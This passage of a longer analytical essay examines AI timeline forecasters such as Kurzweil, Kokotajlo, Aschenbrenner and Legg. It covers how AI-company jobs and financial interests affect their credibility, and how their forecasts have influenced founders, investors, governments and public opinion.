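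(0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20%) / (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20%) = 24% / 22% ≈ 1.1

A reader who had given the date a 20% chance should raise that to about 21%. The table changes only how likely the company is to hire someone whose date it disbelieves:

| Chance of hiring if the company believes the date | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | A reader's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.0 | 33% |
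| 30% | 10% | 1.3 | 24% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 20% |

The top row would apply to a company that hired only forecasters it agreed with. Google's decision to hire Kurzweil belongs near the bottom, because he had built commercial language technology and wanted to build more, and Page, the chief executive, liked him. Page could have made the same offer even if he thought Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 was absurd.

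Google also employs people whose dates conflict with Kurzweil's, such as Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. If hiring someone meant endorsing their forecast, Google would be endorsing both dates. But journalists don't present Erdil's job as proof that AI is fourteen years away, because a later date makes a duller story. This is another selection effect, and it makes opinion at the company look more uniform than it is.

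### How the job made the forecast more credible

Journalists soon began using Kurzweil's job to introduce his predictions. The Blaze's *Top Google Engineer* (2014) reported his prediction that computers would outsmart people within fifteen years, and its headline gave his position but not his name. In 2017, The Independent's *The singularity* attributed his views to a "Google expert". It also wrongly gave 2029 as his date for the singularity, which he expects in 2045. When his last book came out in 2024, PC Gamer called him "Google's AI visionary".

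These descriptions of his job were accurate, or nearly so, but they suggest that the 2029 date came from Google's research, when Kurzweil had published it thirteen years before he joined the company. A reader who already knew his forecast could easily see it attributed to a "top Google engineer" and count it as a second person's prediction.

In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, published in *The New York Times*, Maureen Dowd (2014) wrote that Kurzweil was running a "Manhattan project" at Google to match human intelligence by 2029. Her description made his personal forecast sound like a company deadline. Kurzweil was leading a small team that worked on search and language, whereas the original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

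Publishers and event organizers use the job in the same way. Penguin, Kurzweil's British publisher, includes his Google title in the author biography for *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and the book carries praise from Cerf, also a well-known Google employee. The 2024 speaker biography gives the title and says he has a "thirty-five-year track record of accurate predictions", a claim that the volunteers who graded his predictions for 2009 and 2019 would dispute.

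A forecaster's reputation and a job at an AI company can strengthen each other without anyone having to check the forecaster's predictions. Kurzweil's reputation as a forecaster helped him get his job at Google, and the job then improved that reputation.

He gave the same year before he joined Google and after more than a decade there, so nothing he learned there changed his forecast. Either what he saw happened to agree with his date, or he didn't revise the date in response to it. An outsider can't tell which, so his access to Google's research gives very little extra reason to trust the forecast.

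### Forecasters at OpenAI and Anthropic

Daniel Kokotajlo's job is a better test of the idea that hiring endorses a forecaster, because OpenAI employed him partly to forecast. He joined in 2022, the year after he published *What 2026 looks like*. According to a *New York Times* article republished by the NZ Herald, OpenAI hired him as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which he now runs, describes the work as scenario planning. So OpenAI probably valued his way of thinking about the future, but a company can want to hear about a scenario without expecting it to happen.

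The same article says that Kokotajlo had once predicted AGI for 2050, moved his date earlier after seeing how quickly AI was improving, and by 2024 gave it a 50% chance by 2027. Most of this change came from public information rather than from anything he saw inside OpenAI, because his median for advanced AI was already about 2029 when he wrote the 2021 scenario, before he joined the company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, became known as a forecaster only after he left OpenAI. He had worked there on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dismissed him about two months before he published *Situational Awareness*, so it can't have hired him because of that forecast. His time there matters because he saw a leading laboratory's work from the inside.

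Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other work and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the new job of "chief futurist". The team had existed since September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, quotes Achiam describing his new purpose in the words of that mission. According to Data Phoenix, he would now pursue it by studying how the world will change.

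Achiam had been a safety researcher at OpenAI since 2017 and wasn't known for predictions with specific dates. His promotion, if it was one, couldn't have been an endorsement of a timeline. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) calls the post nominal and says it took him away from day-to-day product safety. Two weeks after the appointment, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) listed him as chief futurist above a biography that still gave his title as head of mission alignment.

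He announced in July that he was leaving, less than five months after taking the title, and OpenAI named no successor at the time. ChatAI's *OpenAI Bolsters AI and Policy Leadership Ahead of Anticipated IPO* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined that month to lead a new team with a similar name, "Strategic Futures". Ball said the team would help the company's leaders shape policy on the most advanced AI. In both cases, a title about the future referred mainly to policy and the effects of AI on society, so it is a poor clue to when OpenAI expects AGI.

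Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic hadn't announced the hire when Mathews and Goldman (2025) revealed it the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, so publicity is an unlikely motive. He works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and on preparing for highly advanced AI.

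He was clearly qualified for that work. He had run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he had also written about voluntary safety commitments at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. But he is married to Anthropic's president and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive, so outsiders can't tell how much these connections helped him get the job. His job reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's expectations that the company hadn't already made public. Dario Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

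### Inside knowledge and financial interest

People inside AI companies know some things that outside forecasters have to guess, such as how well an unreleased model performs, how much computing power the company has ordered, and which experiments have failed. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or so, and less with forecasts ten years out, which depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

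Insiders do not have an especially impressive record, even over short periods. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the one group that mostly expected AI too soon. Kokotajlo made his most successful forecasts in 2021, a year before he had any access to OpenAI's unpublished work. His record is too small a sample to prove that access doesn't matter, but it shows that a careful outsider can do well without it.

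Many employees also own shares in their company, which are worth more if investors expect AGI soon. This can bias even an honest forecaster, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for AI timelines. People who have devoted their careers to AI can be biased even without a financial stake, because it is pleasant to believe that their work is about to matter more than anything else.

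It is useful to check whether a forecaster held the same view before the company started paying them. Kurzweil clearly did, and Kokotajlo had most of his present view before he joined OpenAI. Karnofsky had also published his main arguments years before he went to Anthropic, but he already had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, which he disclosed. That interest is relevant to judging his 2022 defence of futurists, though it doesn't affect how many of Asimov's predictions came true. We can't check Aschenbrenner's forecast this way because he published nothing comparable before he worked at OpenAI.

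A forecaster who leaves an AI company can still have a financial interest in what they predict. The AI Futures Project says that most of its money comes from one major individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of civilization. Donors worried about advanced AI have more reason to support a group that expects it in 2028 than one that expects it in 2080. Sceptics who sell books and newsletters about AI hype have the opposite incentive. Discounting only the forecasts of people who work for AI companies would therefore be inconsistent.

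### What a resignation shows

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which meant risking millions of dollars in shares. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later promised not to take shares away from former employees who hadn't signed, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

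This is strong evidence that he was sincere. He forecast that OpenAI had a good chance of building the most valuable technology in history within a few years, so he must have expected the shares to be worth far more later. People rarely give up that much for an opinion they don't hold. But Toffler and Ehrlich presumably believed their forecasts too, so his sincerity has little bearing on whether the date is right.

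It is unclear whether expecting AGI soon makes people more or less likely to resign. Someone who thinks it is two years away may leave to warn the public, or may stay in the hope of influencing the company at the crucial moment or profiting from it. If both responses are about equally common, a resignation is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

A wave of resignations is better evidence about how a company treats its staff and their work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the employees who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI left within several months, reducing the group from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his count would be more informative if compared with turnover in the company's other teams. Departures on that scale still suggest that something was wrong with how OpenAI handled safety. They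 aren't evidence of when AGI will arrive, since people can lose patience with their managers however far away it is.

People's reasons for leaving also differ, and many are unknown. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam among a new series of departures from safety and alignment work, alongside OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems. Yet Achiam said he had no particular reason for leaving and had been thinking about it for a long time. He wrote that the potential of AI was no longer a secret, so he could work towards a good outcome from outside the leading laboratories. He may have been tactful, but that possibility is a weak basis for claims about what he really thought.

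Aschenbrenner's exit is the only one in which a date may have played a part. OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He says that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Even if his account is right, the line is weak evidence of a secret timetable, because he had written it himself and OpenAI had already said publicly, when it launched his team in July 2023, that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

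## How forecasts have influenced founders, investors, governments and the public

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, says he worked out his date for human-level AI after reading Kurzweil. His career is an unusually clear example of how a forecast can change what somebody does, because he wrote his date down before he was well known.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted its claims that computing power and the world's stock of data would keep growing exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms that could exploit both would become much more valuable, so researchers would probably find some. He expected the big advances to start in the 2020s, when it would become possible to train a model on far more data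 than a person experiences in a lifetime. His reasoning describes the origin of language models better than Kurzweil's own account, which relied on copying the brain.

Legg was a software engineer at the time. According to TIME, he took the date seriously enough to return to university, where he started a doctorate in AI in 2003. Six years later he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg later used the forecast in job interviews, telling applicants how soon AGI might arrive and watching how they reacted, since many people "found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

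Legg (2009) recorded his forecast in a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, so the date does not depend on his later memory. He wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. Expressed as probabilities, his forecast still had 2025 as the most likely year, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He had long doubted Kurzweil's claim that computing power grew doubly exponentially, though he now saw some evidence for it, and he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. He had therefore started from Kurzweil's premise but done his own reasoning.

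Legg now gives 2028 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance, which is slightly later than his old forecast implied. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates. Its peak was in 2025 and its mean in 2028, or 13 and 16 years ahead. For this kind of curve, the point with even odds is:

∛(16² × 13) ≈ 14.9 years ahead

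That is about the end of 2026. Legg has also become more specific about what he expects. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that his 50% estimate refers to a system that can do the mental tasks most people do. He expects an AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. Even so, his date has moved by only a year or two since 2009.

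The forecast clearly changed Legg's life, but it is harder to say whether DeepMind would have existed without it. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis planning a career in AI from about the age of 20. He ran a games studio, apparently to learn management, then took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain works. He might well have started an AI company without Legg.

The singularity movement also helped DeepMind find its first large investor. Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, helped start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. By Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded it. He spoke there in August 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel,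 and that Hassabis planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

This is good evidence that a community of believers can give founders access to money, but it doesn't show that Thiel believed any particular date. He had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because few others would, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. He and the other early investors made about fifty times their money when Google bought the company in 2014, so their return didn't depend on AGI arriving.

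Elon Musk, too, invested because of a belief about what AI might do, which he could have held whether he expected it in 2030 or 2060. Metz and colleagues describe him telling Hassabis that he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replying that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk soon put money into DeepMind. In 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page about whether such machines would destroy humanity, and later that year he helped found OpenAI.

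### Singularity University

Kurzweil's forecasts also became the basis of a business. He and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in September 2008 with several others, including Pete Worden, who directed NASA's Ames Research Center in California and hosted the school there. It was never an accredited university. Digital Trends' *From Google and NASA Singularity U* reports that Google donated $1 million and that the first nine-week course cost $25,000.

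The business came to rely on short courses for executives. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* describes senior Defense Department officials and executives of Fortune 500 companies taking a $12,000 course together. An archived encyclopedia entry from 2013, *Singularity University*, gives the price and size of the executive programme at that time, and Singularity, as the business now calls itself, advertises the current one:

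| Executive programme | Price | Length | Places | Price per day | Income from a full class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $15,000 | 10 days | 40 | $1,500 | $600,000 |
| 2027 | $15,900 | 5 days | 120 | $3,180 | $1.9 million |

Its Singularity sales page promises that the next 100 years will hold 20,000 years of technological change, and adds that "Ray Kurzweil did the math." The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles every ten years, and count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end:

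10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its starting pace gives 10,230 years instead. Both totals depend entirely on the assumption that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, and nobody knows how to measure that pace.

Customers' payments show that Kurzweil's ideas have a market, but there is much less evidence about what executives did differently afterwards. Singularity says that more than 80% of attendees apply what they learned at work. That figure comes from its own survey of customers, and nobody compared them with executives who had taken another course. More than 70% also said their favourite part was meeting the other participants, so many may be paying to meet each other as much as to hear the forecasts. *Singularity Group* lists the car-sharing service Getaround and the drone-delivery company Matternet among the start-ups that came out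 of the programme, but neither business plan needed human-level AI by 2029.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and started a hedge fund of the same name to make money from its forecast. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 returned about 6%.

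Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had never managed a fund, so investors had to judge him mostly by his essays and contacts. That makes the fund unusually strong evidence that a forecast can attract money. He also hired another forecaster, Carl Shulman, as director of research. Shulman had commented on Legg's blog post in 2009, asking how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when others with similar knowledge disagreed.

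The fund's returns are weak evidence for AGI by 2027. It bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with products such as chips, electricity and data centres, and those companies gain whenever developers spend more. An investor who expected a building boom in 2025 and AGI in 2040 could have made the same trades. Aschenbrenner also gains if other investors come to share his view, because they will bid up the shares he already owns.

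### Readers in government

At least one very senior politician has read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told *The New York Times* that he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the newspaper had recently interviewed about the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the White House published an AI plan that favoured faster building and lighter regulation. Vance's interview doesn't show that the scenario changed the administration's policy. If it did have an effect, it may have strengthened his worries about a race with China, which was one of the dangers it was meant to warn against.

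*Situational Awareness* also reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump, who held no government post, recommended it publicly in September 2024. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project of this kind five months earlier. His essays may have influenced the commission, but writers had been comparing AI projects to the Manhattan Project for at least ten years.

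Politicians have also responded to warnings that gave no date. In May 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, that AI posed a risk of extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the developers' warnings less than two weeks later when he proposed steps towards global rules for AI. Guterres was reacting to who had signed and how alarmed they were. But the same paper quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, telling Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing.

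### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

A forecast can become more accurate because people act on it. One example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed a trend in how many components fitted on a chip. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps that extended the trend about 15 years ahead, and chip makers in Asia and Europe joined in from the late 1990s.

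The roadmaps listed how small a chip's features should be in each future year and what every stage of manufacturing would have to achieve to reach that size. They marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. The roadmaps solved a coordination problem. A company that makes lenses for printing chips has no reason to develop a finer one unless chip makers will be ready to use it, and chip makers can't plan a new factory unless the lens will exist. With a shared timetable, each could invest expecting the others to do the same. Companies also feared falling behind rivals who kept to it. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

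But sharing a target did not get chipmakers past a physical limit. The 2001 roadmap projected that chips would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, and clock speeds levelled off far below that.

AI has no official roadmap, but forecasts can affect its progress through spending. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a laboratory that persuades investors to multiply its budget by ten can immediately buy as much computation as its old budget would have bought after:

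log₂(10) × 2.5 ≈ 8.3 years

Belief in a short timeline can therefore bring a large training run forward by years. Whether that run produces human-level AI still depends on how ability grows with computation, which investors don't control. A forecast can also make its own prediction less likely to come true. *AI 2027* presents two endings in the hope that readers will prevent the worse one, so if that ending doesn't happen, it could be a sign of the forecast's influence.

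Sociologists have studied this process in many technologies, including biotechnology and nanotechnology, in a field called the sociology of expectations. A promise attracts money and allies and gives scattered people a common plan. Harro van Lente, one of the first to develop the idea, emphasized that promises then turn into obligations, because people who have accepted money for a goal have to pursue it.

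If this theory fits AI, investors should have funded it before there were many results. DeepMind is a good example, since Thiel invested when few people took AGI seriously. Promises should also have become commitments. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, their agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI, so the terms depended on a technology that had only been forecast.

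After about 2012, however, investors responded more to results. Metz and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Baidu offered Geoffrey Hinton and two students $12 million after they published a striking advance in image recognition, which led to the auction that Google won. Page wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing its program play Atari games. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter, recalls Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, saying that nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. Despite this praise, when OpenAI's leaders visited Gates in 2022, he doubted that large language models would work and said he would stay sceptical until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later they showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 questions correctly.

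The theory therefore fits the early years of AGI companies better than the boom that followed. Promises helped researchers gain support when they had little else to offer, but most of the money came later, attracted by working systems.

### Arguments passed down from Vinge

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think the singularity writers also shaped how respectable experts argue. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists", and distinguish those who consider this inevitable from those who consider it likely. In their account, Vinge set the pattern by arguing in 1983 that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical steps leading to it, and by adding ten years later that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines. Kurzweil contributed the law of accelerating returns.

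Fisher and Severini find the same pattern in writers who distance themselves from the idea of the singularity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gates, Musk, Thiel and OpenAI's Sam Altman all endorsed, Nick Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts. But only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's organizers had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts' answers reintroduced singularity thinking. They also think that Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), replaces Kurzweil's cosmic destiny with a technology that grows by its own logic and that people can hardly stop.

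These arguments are similar, but that doesn't prove that each writer got them from the last. Fisher and Severini themselves mention Henry Adams, an American historian who extrapolated the growth of coal production in 1904 and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams reached that idea without computers, so Suleyman could have reached his without Vinge's influence. The point about Bostrom's survey is stronger, though it applies less to AI Impacts' later surveys, which invited thousands of researchers from mainstream conferences.

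Their most important claim is that a company or country has a reason to hurry once it believes that AGI is inevitable and that the first to build it will gain a huge advantage. Its rivals then have a reason to hurry too, which strengthens the belief even if nobody has good evidence for the date. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis now complains of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom between laboratories. Sixteen years after he went to the Singularity Summit to look for money, he also said people would look back and realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

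David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, says in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that people interpreted ChatGPT as a sign of the singularity because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had spent years preparing them to. Sceptical intellectuals, he says, had not spread a rival story as widely. He attributes the rapid progress to AI researchers sharing their data and code and competing on public tests, so that a good idea spreads almost at once.

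His account is plausible, but he gives no evidence about what the public had read. He also misremembers Kurzweil's forecast, putting the singularity around 2030 instead of 2045. Most people probably know the idea of machines overtaking humanity from films such as *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, before Kurzweil's first book. Nobody seems to have tested the claim by comparing how people who knew Kurzweil's ideas and people who didn't reacted to ChatGPT.

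These beliefs could be true even if Donoho, Fisher and Severini are completely right about where they came from. Legg got his premise from a popular book with many failed predictions, but he was right that computation and data would transform AI. The history matters mainly when people treat the number of believers as evidence. If a founder, a philosopher and an official all took their date from Kurzweil, their agreement adds very little to his original argument.

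### Why confident forecasters get attention

Philip Tetlock's research on political experts suggests that fame is a poor guide to accuracy. Among the 284 experts he studied, those journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, and their forecasts tended to be worse. Tetlock attributed this to differences in how experts think. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs tell simpler and bolder stories, which suit television and newspapers.

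Kurzweil resembles what Tetlock calls a hedgehog, an expert who relies on one big idea, since he applies accelerating returns to everything from chips to lifespans. Tetlock's finding that more famous experts forecast less accurately is only a tendency, and it comes from experts on politics and economics. It is a reason to ignore fame when judging a forecast, but not to assume that a famous forecaster is wrong.

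Experiments help explain why audiences reward confidence. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the probability that shares would rise. The first adviser was well calibrated, and the second gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the second adviser and think he knew more. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident group members gained higher status because the others took their confidence for competence.

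People's preference for confident sources can disappear once they see who was wrong. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. People found a confident witness more believable at first, but after both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, they trusted the one who had been less sure of it. Long-range forecasters rarely lose trust this way, because decades can pass before anybody can check their dates.

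### Whether short timelines change public opinion

Much of the public already expects advanced AI soon. In 2023 the AIMS survey, a regular American survey about AI and morality, asked people to guess how many years away AGI was. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that they expected it within five years, by about 2028, and that many supported regulations and bans to slow AI down. AI researchers surveyed that year gave 2047 as the date for machines that could do every task better than people. The two surveys used different definitions, and people answering the AIMS survey may have guessed a number without having thought about AGI before.

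Swedes seem less convinced than Americans that AGI is coming. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people for *When Will AI Transform Society?* and found that 82.6% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, but far fewer expected AGI. Respondents could say that a development was unlikely, which may account for some of the difference from the American results.

Surveys like these can't show whether an early date makes people want regulation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which covers the AIMS results from 2021 to 2023, found that Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner and became more supportive of banning technologies related to it. But ChatGPT was released during that period, which could have caused both changes. Another analysis of the 2023 data, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), tried to explain support for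 slowing or banning AI by how risky people thought it was and how far they trusted companies and the government, but did not include their AI timelines.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether AI timeline forecasts affect public opinion. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then said how worried they were about losing jobs to machines and whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

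Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry or support for the policies, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Reading one of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but didn't change what they wanted the government to do. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers tentatively suggest that people found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

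The experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, a difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have to be at least about 6 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Participants also read only one short text, whereas people who follow the news see such forecasts repeatedly. The policies dealt mainly with jobs, so the results don't show whether an early date would increase support for safety tests or a pause in AI development.

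This is only one experiment, but it is the best evidence available on the question, and it does not support the common assumption that an earlier date will make people demand action. Even so, ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of the 1,330 American adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to control AI, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans.
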